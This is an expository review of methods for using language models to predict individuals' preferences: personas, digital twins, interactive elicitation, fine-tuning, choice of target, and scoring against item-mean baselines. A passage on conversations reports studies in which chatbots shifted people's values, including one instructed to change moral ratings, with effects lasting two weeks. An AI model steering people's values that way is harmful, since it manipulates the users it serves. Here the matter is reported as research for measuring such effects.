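# Testing whether language-model predictions of individual preferences hold across people and kinds of decision

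## How language models are used to predict a person's preferences

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow it. If the input describes a person and asks a question, the output can serve as a guess at that person's answer. Researchers and companies now use language models to estimate how an individual would answer a survey, which product she would buy, or what she would want someone else to do on her behalf. A preference predictor is any method that uses a language model to predict a particular person's answer or choice. The persona is the information the model receives about the person, which can range from a few demographic facts to a long interview. A digital twin is a language model that is given extensive data about one real person and told to answer as that person.

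Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that market research firms sell simulated customers as a fast substitute for surveys, and that one such start-up recently raised $100 million. In hospitals, a patient preference predictor could estimate which treatment a patient who can no longer speak would choose. Software agents that shop, negotiate or fill in forms for a user need to estimate what the user would want at each step. Simulated citizens could also represent absent ones in collective decisions. In an early example, *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skills evaluate Canada's national AI strategy.

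People usually use language models to predict a person's preferences when the person's real answer is missing or hard to get. Without that answer to compare against, a wrong prediction can go unnoticed. Someone must therefore judge, from how well the predictor did on one group of people and one set of questions, whether it will do well on others.

### One prediction from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to predict what Joan, a fictional 58-year-old school bus driver in Ohio, thinks of a higher property tax to keep the town library open. The steps that follow are the usual ones.

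The researcher first collects information about Joan. She might fill in a form about her age, schooling, religion and party, answer fifty opinion questions, or talk to an interviewer for two hours. The researcher also asks her the library question, on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour), and does not give her answer to the model. A question or choice put to people in this way is called an item. Joan's answer is held-out, meaning that the people building the predictor cannot see it until the test.

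The model then receives a single block of text, the prompt, which contains an instruction, the persona, the item with its permitted answers, and the format for the reply. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 1,052 Americans, instructed the model to answer "exactly as this person would, based only on what you can infer about them". The reply is usually one number or one of the listed options. Some researchers instead request a probability for each option, which allows partial credit when the probabilities are nearly even.

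If the model predicts 5 and Joan answered 6, the prediction is off by one point. Two comparisons help show how good that is. The first is with how consistently people answer. Joan might answer 5 herself if asked again in two weeks, so a careful study asks people the same questions twice and measures their retest agreement, which is how often or how closely they repeat their earlier answers. The second is with a rule that predicts the town's average answer for everyone. If that average is 5, the rule would have done just as well here without using any information about Joan.

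In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the survey answers of 88 paid survey-takers in the United States. Each person answered 25 demographic questions and then three surveys of 15 to 19 opinion questions, on subjects such as crime, immigration and health costs. After each survey, the model predicted the answers the person had just given. The next prompt contained both the predictions and the real answers, with an instruction to prefer the real ones where they differed. The model then predicted answers to 43 further questions, which the participants also answered themselves.

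On the seven-point scale, these predictions missed by 1.22 steps on average. The software also recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen number. It kept the twin's answer when that probability was above 75 percent and returned the question to the human when it was below. The twin kept 51 percent of the questions and missed by 0.97 steps on them, against 1.47 on the questions that went back, so the model was more accurate when it was more confident. The overall error of 1.22 is harder to interpret, because where most people give similar answers, predicting the most common answer for everyone could do about as well.

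### What goes into the persona

The simplest persona is a demographic prompt, a line or short list of facts about the person. Peng and colleagues' version uses 14 facts, including region, age, education, party, religious attendance and household income. The model infers the rest from patterns in its training text about how such people tend to answer. Two people with the same 14 facts produce the same prompt, so any difference between the predictions for them is random, and a better model would not change this. If Joan votes like her neighbours but loathes property taxes because her brother lost his house over one, nothing in the prompt indicates her dislike of the tax.

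Past survey answers can narrow that gap. The researcher pastes survey questions Joan has already answered, with her answers, into the prompt and leaves out the item to predict. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares this kind of persona with a purely demographic one on attitudes to retirement. In the digital-twin studies of Peng and colleagues, each persona included a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters of text.

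*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) tests whether predictions improve when a person's survey answers are first organized into a profile. One model rewrote each person's answers in three parts, covering their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. A second model then made predictions from either the profile or the raw answers. Across 100 respondents, predictions from the profile were more accurate by 1.27 percentage points with one small OpenAI model and by 1.19 with another. Most of this modest gain came from the values part, and it appeared mainly in questions about whether people would buy a product at a given price. The values part draws on people's earlier statements of what they would pay, which are similar to the pricing questions, so relevance to the question probably matters more than how the answers are organized.

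An interview transcript records a person's own account of her life, but the questions are not the same for everyone. Park and colleagues built an automated voice interviewer that followed a fixed script and generated follow-up questions, and they put the full transcript into the prompt. They explain that sometimes the person has already given the answer in reply to a question about something else. In other cases, the model has to combine what the person said with general knowledge. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

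Transcripts can also be too long to fit conveniently in a prompt. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected interviews with 1,000 public figures, averaging 11.5 hours per person. They built personas from the oldest 80 percent of each person's interviews and tested them on the most recent 20 percent. For 100 of the figures, they compared a long prompt containing 1,000 past exchanges in date order with a shorter one containing the 100 past exchanges most similar to the new question. The long prompt led to fewer contradictions of known facts, while the short one reproduced personality traits better. Given only the person's name, the model still picked the right option in 85.9 percent of multiple-choice questions about what the person had said, compared with 89.3 percent when given the longest history. Some of that accuracy must come from the figures' fame, which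 would not help with Joan, since a model's training text is unlikely to contain anything about her. Wrong options that are easy to rule out may explain more of it.

### Letting the model choose the questions

The personas above are fixed before the prediction starts, and much of their content may be irrelevant to the item. In interactive elicitation, the model generates a question, the person answers, and the model uses the conversation so far to generate the next question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as generative active task elicitation (GATE).

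They set it out as a trade-off. Let f be the person's own rule for judging cases, s the record of the conversation, and f̂(s) the predictor that results when a model receives that record. A good way of asking questions makes the following quantity small, on average over people:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here C is the effort the conversation takes from the person, such as the number of words typed, and A is the gap between the person's judgements and the predicted ones. The weights α and β set how much each matters. Everyone in the experiments had five minutes, so the methods were compared only on A.

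Li and colleagues used a language model to generate three types of question: borderline cases for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"), and open questions, such as what hobbies the person has and why they like them. The researchers then gave the model the transcript and a new case in a fresh prompt, and it returned the probability that the person would say yes. The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

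GATE did better than participants' written descriptions of their own preferences in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Each combination of method and subject had 20 to 30 participants, so many of the differences were inconclusive. In the email task, the written descriptions made predictions slightly worse than having no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. People do not always think of their own rules when asked for a general description, and a borderline case can bring out a judgement they left out.

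GATE keeps the preferences in a transcript, which the model has to reinterpret each time. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns the conversation into written rules. It starts from sample requests, such as "get me something to drink with my sandwich", each with several acceptable responses. The model lists the features on which those responses differ, such as hot or cold, sweet or plain, and asks the user about any that the conversation has not yet settled. It then writes rules such as "Always serve drinks cold" and applies them to later requests. If accuracy falls unusually far below its earlier level, the system can ask the user another question. It adopts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on past decisions.

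In a study with 30 participants aged 18 to 30, CLIPR chose the preferred response in 84.0 percent of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 69.5 percent for GATE. On scenarios meant to be unfamiliar, the figures were 87.3 and 85.3 percent, too close to tell the systems apart. Oddly, both systems did better on the unfamiliar scenarios. A likely reason is that these scenarios changed the objects, the social setting or the vocabulary but still depended on the same seven preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume that preferences do not change while the system is in use. For each of their larger tests, they invented a preference profile and had another language model play the user. This can show whether CLIPR recovers a known set of preferences, but not whether real people's preferences are as orderly.

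### Training on other people's answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas the methods described so far change only the prompt. The developer collects many examples, each consisting of one person's persona, an item and that person's real answer, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come closer to the real answers. To predict Joan's answers, the developer puts her persona in the prompt as before. The model has learned a general link between kinds of people and kinds of answers from the other people's examples.

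In *Decoding the Human Factor*, a paper from the company OMGene, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on volunteers' choices in scenarios about trust, conflict and risk. The persona was a list of scores from psychological questionnaires. They trained on 75 percent of the scenarios and tested on the rest. With scores for five personality traits, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42 to 48 percent. With 20 traits, the fine-tuned model reached 62 percent. Most questions had five options, so blind guessing would give about 20 percent. The 42 percent before fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the same model scored only 24 percent on a measure that gives rare and common answers equal weight, as one would expect if it mostly picked popular options.

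Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a model, but they trained it on some participants' answers and then had it predict other participants' answers to the same questions. This tests whether the method works on new people, while the OMGene test used new scenarios. A method could pass one test and fail the other.

### Matching the average, the spread and the person

"The predictor matched the survey" can mean several things. Suppose Joan and two neighbours answer 6, 4 and 2 on a seven-point item. The table gives three sets of predictions, each accurate in some respect.

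| What matches | How to check it | Predictions for people who answered 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The average answer | Compare the mean prediction with the mean answer | 4, 4, 4 |
| The spread of answers | Compare the standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary | 2, 6, 4 |
| Each person's own answer | Compare each prediction with the same person's answer, or correlate the two across people | 6, 4, 2 |

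The predictions 2, 6, 4 have the right average and spread but are wrong about all three people. They miss by 2.7 steps on average, while predicting 4 for everyone misses by only 1.3. A developer who cares only about average error may end up with a predictor that gives everyone similar predictions.

How much this matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know whether customers on the whole prefer one package to another needs only averages. A city that wants to know how divided its residents are also needs the spread of their preferences. Joan's doctors need to know what Joan herself would prefer.

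Even predictions about groups can be wrong. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and that errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the same report, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look almost universal.

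### How a new use can differ from the test

A predictor that worked for Americans who join online survey panels may do worse for Brazilian farmers, or for Americans who never join such panels. It matters how much the new people differ from the original ones. Park and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on people it had not been trained on, but these people came from the same pool of recruits as those in the training data. They differed much less from the training group than people in another country or speakers of another language would.

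The decisions may also be of a different type. A decision type is a class of choices that share subject matter, stakes and format, such as policy opinions, purchases or treatment choices. Many tests on "new" questions cover only one type. Chan and colleagues took their 43 test questions from the same six surveys as the questions whose answers the model had already received. The held-out scenarios in the OMGene study came from the same bank of 55 as the training scenarios. Good results in such tests are evidence about similar questions, but they don't show how well a model could use Joan's opinions on crime and health costs to predict whether she would accept a risky operation.

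A predictor's overall accuracy can also change when only the proportions of different groups change. Imagine a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time for retired people and 60 percent of the time for students. It scores 70 percent when tested on equal numbers of each, but 62 percent when nine in ten users are students, although its accuracy within each group is the same. Real samples are unbalanced too. People without a high school degree made up 2.3 percent of Park and colleagues' participants, against a target of 10.6 percent.

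The mix of questions has the same effect. In Ye and colleagues' study, pricing was only one of the 17 tasks but made up a third of the scored items. When the researchers gave each task equal weight, the overall advantage of their structured profile remained statistically significant for only one of the two models.

Most real uses involve several of these changes at once. If a hospital adopted a predictor that had been accurate on opinion surveys, its patients would be older and sicker than the survey panel, the choices would be about ventilators rather than library taxes, and the hardest cases would come up far more often. If accuracy then fell, the hospital could not tell from the drop alone which change caused it.

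## Deciding what counts as the person's preference

A test of a preference predictor compares each prediction with a target preference, which is something the person said or did. The target could be Joan's answer to a survey question about a library tax or her vote on that tax, and the two may differ. The same predictions can therefore look accurate against one target and poor against another. A developer should state the target before gathering any data, because after seeing the results it is easy to favour the target that makes the predictor look better.

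Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave digital twins a series of problems on which people show well-known biases. One, about a vaccine, tested for omission bias, the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. About 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but across five language models, only 0.2 to 9.4 percent of twins did. If the target is how people answer, the twins were badly wrong. The data cannot show whether the twins gave the answer people would reach after thinking it over, because nobody asked people to do that, and a developer who wanted to predict considered judgements would have needed to collect some.

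The target should depend on how the predictions will be used. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 language models with Lithuanian employees who had filled in a workplace survey. They point out that a pilot study may need only the direction of an effect, while choosing the sample size for a larger study also requires the effect's strength and the spread of answers. They fixed their analysis plan before running any model, so the results could not influence their choice of standard.

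### Four possible targets

Suppose Joan says in a survey that life is priceless, then drives without a seatbelt. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses this combination as an example of a gap between intention and action, and attributes the gap to limited self-control or inattention. The table lists possible targets for a predictor.

| Target | In Joan's case | What could confirm a prediction |
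|---|---|---|
| A stated answer | How important she says her safety is | Her answer to that question, in that wording |
| A choice with real consequences | Whether she buckles up tomorrow | A record of what she does when she bears the result |
| A judgement after reflection and information | What she thinks of her habit after seeing crash figures and taking time to consider them | Her answer after that process, and again some weeks later |
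| What she would want in circumstances not yet met | How much risk she would accept if she were raising a grandchild | Her choice if that happens, set against a prediction recorded beforehand |

Suppose Joan says that life is priceless but doesn't wear a seatbelt. A model could correctly predict what she says, and a car insurer would still be wrong to infer from that prediction that she wears one.

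Economists call what people say they want their stated preference, and what their choices imply their revealed preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues argue that neither is automatically better, even though choices have consequences that statements often lack. Economists often estimate how much people value their lives from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the people who take those jobs have unusual preferences. The method also depends on workers weighing small changes in their risk of death, which people do badly. Joan's drive without a seat belt is just as hard to interpret. She may care little about the risk, she may have forgotten the belt, or she may think two miles is too short to matter. A predictor could correctly predict that she would drive unbuckled and still be wrong about whether she would like a car that reminds her to buckle up.

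Judgements made after reflection are harder to collect because someone has to decide which facts Joan sees, who presents them, and when she has thought for long enough. These choices can affect the result, so the description of the target should include them. A predictor that does well on quick answers will also do well on considered ones, except for people who change their minds, and those people are the reason for asking anyone to reflect.

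If a researcher asks Joan today what she would want as the guardian of a grandchild, she can only answer about a situation she is imagining. To confirm a prediction about what she would want if she actually became a guardian, the researcher has to record the prediction and wait. With enough participants, some will eventually become guardians. People who are already guardians can report what they came to want, but Joan may differ from them. For patients who can no longer answer, the researcher may never be able to confirm the prediction.

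An experiment by Abdel Haq and colleagues shows how much the choice of target limits what a study can conclude. They gave 2,907 Americans pairs of written life stories that differed in income, length of life and working conditions, and asked each person which life they would prefer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories, and they estimate that it correctly identified the majority's stated preference between whole lives in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. Abdel Haq and colleagues say their evidence cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

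### How often people repeat their own answers

Even a person's answer to a single question can change when the question is repeated. Suppose Joan picks option A over option B nine times out of ten, with no pattern to the exceptions. The best possible predictor would choose A every time and be right 90 percent of the time. More information about her views would not raise that figure.

Her retest agreement, the chance that two of her answers match, is lower. If q is the probability that she gives her usual answer, and the two answers are independent, then for a choice between two options

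retest agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Joan's expected retest agreement is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent. A predictor can score higher than this, up to 90 percent, because it can always name her usual choice, while her own earlier answer sometimes differs from it. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it out of habit, her measured agreement will be too high, and so will the estimated limit on the predictor's accuracy.

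The same effect can make a model look better than it is when it is compared with other people as a predictor. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice did. They note that this may be partly because the model's answers were less noisy, and they used a separate calculation to account for it. Repeated answers from many people let researchers estimate how much of the variation is noise, which matters for scoring.

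How consistently people answer the same question depends heavily on the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features varied at random to make the pairs harder to recognize. For each of these pairs, the researchers measured response stability as the share of a participant's answers that matched the patient the participant chose more often, so the lowest possible value is 50 percent.

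The analysis in the larger of their two studies included 52 participants. On three pairs of patients where nearly everyone agreed, participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on average. On three controversial pairs, they did so between 86 and 88 percent of the time. Only five participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. On one controversial pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. Reversals were most common where a statistical model of the person's other choices gave the two patients similar priority, which suggests that participants found these cases close.

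Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of two different people, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73 percent. Part of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to so few choices, since models from different sessions agreed on only 89 percent even when a fixed rule generated the choices.

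Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often on harder pairs. They then trained a small neural network on each person's own choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, errors also tended to increase as more time passed between the training and test questions. The 404 were the more persistent of over 1,200 people who had passed the attention checks, so the general public might change their answers more often.

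A changed answer can be noise, such as a slip or a nearly arbitrary choice between two patients who seem equally deserving, and a predictor should ignore it. It can also come from learning, where the person works out what matters to her as she goes, so her later answers are a better guide than her earlier ones. Or she may have changed her mind, in which case an old prediction was right when someone made it but is now out of date. The pattern of changes over time offers some evidence of which explanation is correct. Noisy answers should switch back and forth, as much within a session as between sessions. Learning should slow down as her views settle, and a change of mind should last.

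The pattern of a person's choices often isn't enough to show which answers reflect their preference, though. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers are the better target, or forming a clearer view, in which case the late ones are. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

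A persona collected earlier can become outdated when many people change their minds. Zhang and Ma tested digital twins on surveys that ran in several waves through the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that adding the date and recent events to the prompt did not consistently improve accuracy.

### Preferences that form while people answer

When we attribute a difference in Joan's answers to noise or a changed mind, we assume that she had a preference before anyone asked her. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering. His main evidence is that two ways of asking can produce opposite rankings when they should produce the same one.

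Slovic describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The first bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average, and participants chose the two about equally often. The researchers then asked participants for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Participants put a higher price on the second bet about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the second.

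Reversals probably occur because naming a price in money draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. When later researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics, by testing for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to be consistent, but few everyday decisions provide that kind of training.

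A predictor that was right about both choices and prices in the casino would have to rank the same two bets in opposite orders for the same person. Real stakes do not settle which order is the true one, so "a choice with real consequences" is too vague a target until someone specifies how the person makes the choice.

In their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Simon and colleagues (2008) suggest that people form such preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later ones. If so, even a perfect record of one decision could be a poor guide to the next. However, Slovic applies the idea to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. The near-perfect stability on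 easy kidney cases also suggests that people bring some firm priorities with them.

A prediction can arguably be right about a preference that does not yet exist, just as a forecast can be right about tomorrow's rain. Joan may have no opinion on a sewer bond she has never heard of, but she will have one ten minutes after a canvasser explains it, and a prediction can match that opinion. The prediction target then has to include who asks her, in what words, and with which options. Such a prediction is good enough for a pollster who wants to know what people will say. It is a weaker basis for acting for Joan without asking her, because a different canvasser might have left her with a different opinion.

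Another reply is that Joan's values, habits and experience may lead her to the same answer whichever reasonable way she considers the question. If she would support the bond when choosing, when naming a price, and after a week's thought, then a prediction that she supports it is right in a stronger sense. Researchers can check for this by asking about the same item in several ways.

A sceptic would answer that when different ways of asking a question produce different answers, there is no further preference for a prediction to get right. Slovic cites a proposal that designers of surveys on environmental values should work as architects, helping people build a defensible view, and not as archaeologists, digging one up. For such items, a single confident prediction hides the conflict between answers, and it would be better to help Joan work out what she thinks. The sceptic and the defender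 may be describing different items, and asking each question in more than one way would show which items fit each view.

### When the conversation changes the answer

When a predictor interviews people, the interview may help create the preference that the prediction then matches. When the GATE participant accepted an .edu address that his own written rule excluded, the example may have uncovered a rule he already followed, or it may have prompted him to make one up. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that interviews by a language model brought out arguments and considerations that a thorough standard survey had missed, and that text and voice interviews led to different styles of answer. These findings are a reason to use interviews, but also to check how they affect people. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) treats the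 questions themselves as a possible influence, and compares a few yes-or-no questions about preferences with a more demanding dialogue before a choice.

Even a model told to stay neutral can have an effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city that would not suit one's partner. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second, 150 of them, chosen at random, discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations.

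People who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference was close to zero after the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The conversations took several minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. People's ratings of the model did not predict how far they moved, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

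In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had chatbots give 336 people the same facts about American defence spending, framed neutrally, in favour of a cut, or in favour of an increase. People's stated preferences tended to follow the framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured a cut, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase. Average shifts can therefore hide movements in opposite directions. The study left out another 178 recruits, some because they had not finished the six required exchanges, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

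Some effects last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to raise some of their ratings and lower others. The ratings it tried to raise went from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were at 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower went from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Conversations on non-moral subjects did not change the ratings. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, which an honest interviewer would not do, so the experiment shows that a shift can last at least two weeks but not how often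 an ordinary interview causes one.

A developer can find out whether a conversational method changes people's preferences by assigning them to it at random. One group has the conversation, and a comparison group spends the same amount of time talking about something unrelated. Later, everyone answers the target questions by another method in which the predictor plays no part, such as a questionnaire from a separate team or a paid choice. Because chance decided who had the conversation, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from it. If everyone also answered beforehand, the developer can calculate the effect much as Rahman and colleagues did:

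effect = (average change in the conversation group) − (average change in the comparison group)

The subtraction removes changes caused by the passage of time or by answering twice. Answering beforehand may itself set people thinking, so a random half of each group should skip that step. The developer should take the later measurement at least twice, once on the same day and again after a few weeks. The temporary shift that Rahman and colleagues found would not have shown up in a late measurement alone, and in a single early one it would have looked the same as the lasting change in the Teng experiment. The developer should also compare the spread of answers in the two groups, in case some people moved up and others down. A single later measurement needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, about the size Rahman and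 colleagues found.

The predictor has captured a passing state if its predictions match people's answers on the day of the conversation but not two weeks later, when the groups no longer differ. If the groups still differ, the conversation has changed people's minds, and part of the predictor's accuracy may come from that change. This is an error if the target is what people would have said without the conversation, and the comparison group shows how large it is. If the target is a judgement after reflection, some change is intended. The developer then has to check whether people still stand by their reasons, and whether they moved in different directions according to their own values. If nearly everyone moved the same way, whatever they thought at the start, the direction probably came from the conversation.

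## Scoring predictions so that knowledge of the individual shows

After choosing the target, a developer needs a score, a rule for turning predictions and real answers into a number. Several common scores are high even for predictions that use no information about the person.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate three proposals for their town from 0 to 100. Ana gives 90 to a new park, 40 to a night bus and 20 to a toll road. Ben gives 70, 60 and 20. The item mean, or average human answer to an item, is 80 for the park, 50 for the bus and 20 for the road. A predictor that gives these means for both people misses four of the six answers by 10 points and gets the other two right, for a mean error of 6.7 points. The correlation between its predictions and the answers, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match and 0 is no linear relation, is about 0.97 for Ana and 0.94 for Ben. Despite these high scores,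 the predictor can't show which of them is keener on the night bus, because it gives 50 for both.

An item-mean baseline predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. It scores well when people largely agree, and also when some questions get much higher answers than others.

### Four scores for the same predictions

A person's answer to an item is y, the prediction is ŷ and the item mean is m. The person's deviation is d = y − m, and the predicted deviation is d̂ = ŷ − m. Ana's deviations are +10, −10 and 0, and Ben's are −10, +10 and 0.

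The simplest score is accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (average of |ŷ − y|) / (range of the scale)

When Joan answers 6 on the seven-point library question and the model predicts 5, the prediction is off by 1 on a scale with a range of 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If the options have no order, accuracy is the share of exact matches. Scores on ordered scales look better than they are, because a predictor would score 0 only if it picked the opposite end of the scale every time. If people's answers covered the scale evenly, random guesses would score 0.67, and predicting the midpoint for everyone would score 0.75.

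The correlation between two lists of numbers a and b, with averages ā and b̄, is

r(a, b) = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²]

The correlation between predicted and actual answers measures different things depending on which answers are compared. Correlation across questions compares one person's answers to all the questions with the predictions for them. It is high when the predictor ranks the questions as that person does. Most people rank them in roughly the same way, so predicting the average answer to each question can score well. Correlation across people compares everyone's answers to one question with the predictions for them. The question's mean is the same for everyone and cannot raise this score, so the predictor has to put the people in the right order to score well.

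The squared correlation of deviations, or deviation R² for short, pools all people and items after subtracting the item means:

deviation R² = [r(d, d̂)]²

Deviation R² is the share of the item-mean baseline's squared error that the predictions could remove after the best possible rescaling. A deviation R² of 5 percent would shrink the typical error by only about 2.5 percent.

The table compares the item-mean predictor with an offset predictor, which subtracts 20 from every true answer. The offset predictor therefore gives 70, 20 and 0 for Ana and 50, 40 and 0 for Ben.

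| Score | Item-mean predictor | Offset predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 6.7 points | 20 points |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Correlation across questions | 0.97 and 0.94 | 1 and 1 |
| Correlation across people, night bus | None (same prediction for both) | 1 |
| Deviation R² | None (no predicted deviations) | 1 |

The offset predictor has three times the error, yet it captures every difference between Ana and Ben. A developer could repair it by adding 20 to each prediction, while no adjustment of that kind would make the item-mean predictor tell them apart. (With only two people, a correlation across people can only be 1, −1 or undefined. Real tests use hundreds.)

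Correlations also have a weakness, since they ignore the overall scale of the predicted deviations. If a predictor gave exactly one-tenth of every real deviation, its deviation R² would still be 1, although its predictions for Ana and Ben would differ by only two points on the park. Individual fidelity is how well predicted deviations match the same person's real deviations, so judging it requires a measure of error as well as a correlation.

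### Two studies of the same digital twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, present Twin-2K-500, a public data set for building and testing digital twins. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions in four waves, taking each person almost two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk. The researchers held out the answers to 88 questions, which came from 16 experiments on biases in judgement and a survey asking whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. Each person's twin received the rest of their answers from the first three waves. In the fourth wave, people answered the 88 questions again and saw the same version of each experiment as before.

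The twins' average accuracy was 71.7 percent. People reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, so Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached about 88 percent of the retest benchmark. But random guessing was 59.2 percent accurate, which is already 72 percent of that benchmark, so only ratios above 72 percent show better prediction than guessing. The main comparison also included no baseline that used the average answer or only demographic facts.

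Peng and colleagues then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers registered the studies and the basic measures in advance. Besides the full twins, they tested the same model with 14 demographic facts about each person and with no personal information.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
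|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over no personal information, but it beat the demographic facts by only 0.002, which was too small to distinguish from chance. It improved the correlation more, but 0.20 is still weak. The model with no personal information had a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the predictions varied with the version. A tester can avoid this by treating each version as a separate item.

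Correlation can rise while accuracy barely changes. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics alone might predict 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full-record twins rank the two people correctly. On the actual item about lack of control, using the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

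The two studies reported similar accuracies, 0.72 and 0.75, but seemed to disagree. One reported twins that came close to people's own consistency, and the other reported twins whose predictions barely distinguished one person from another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that the studies used different scores. In their reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 test, the twins reached 89.0 percent of retest accuracy, while an item-mean baseline, which uses no information specific to the individual, reached 92.6 percent. A figure near 88 percent is therefore possible without any knowledge of the individual.

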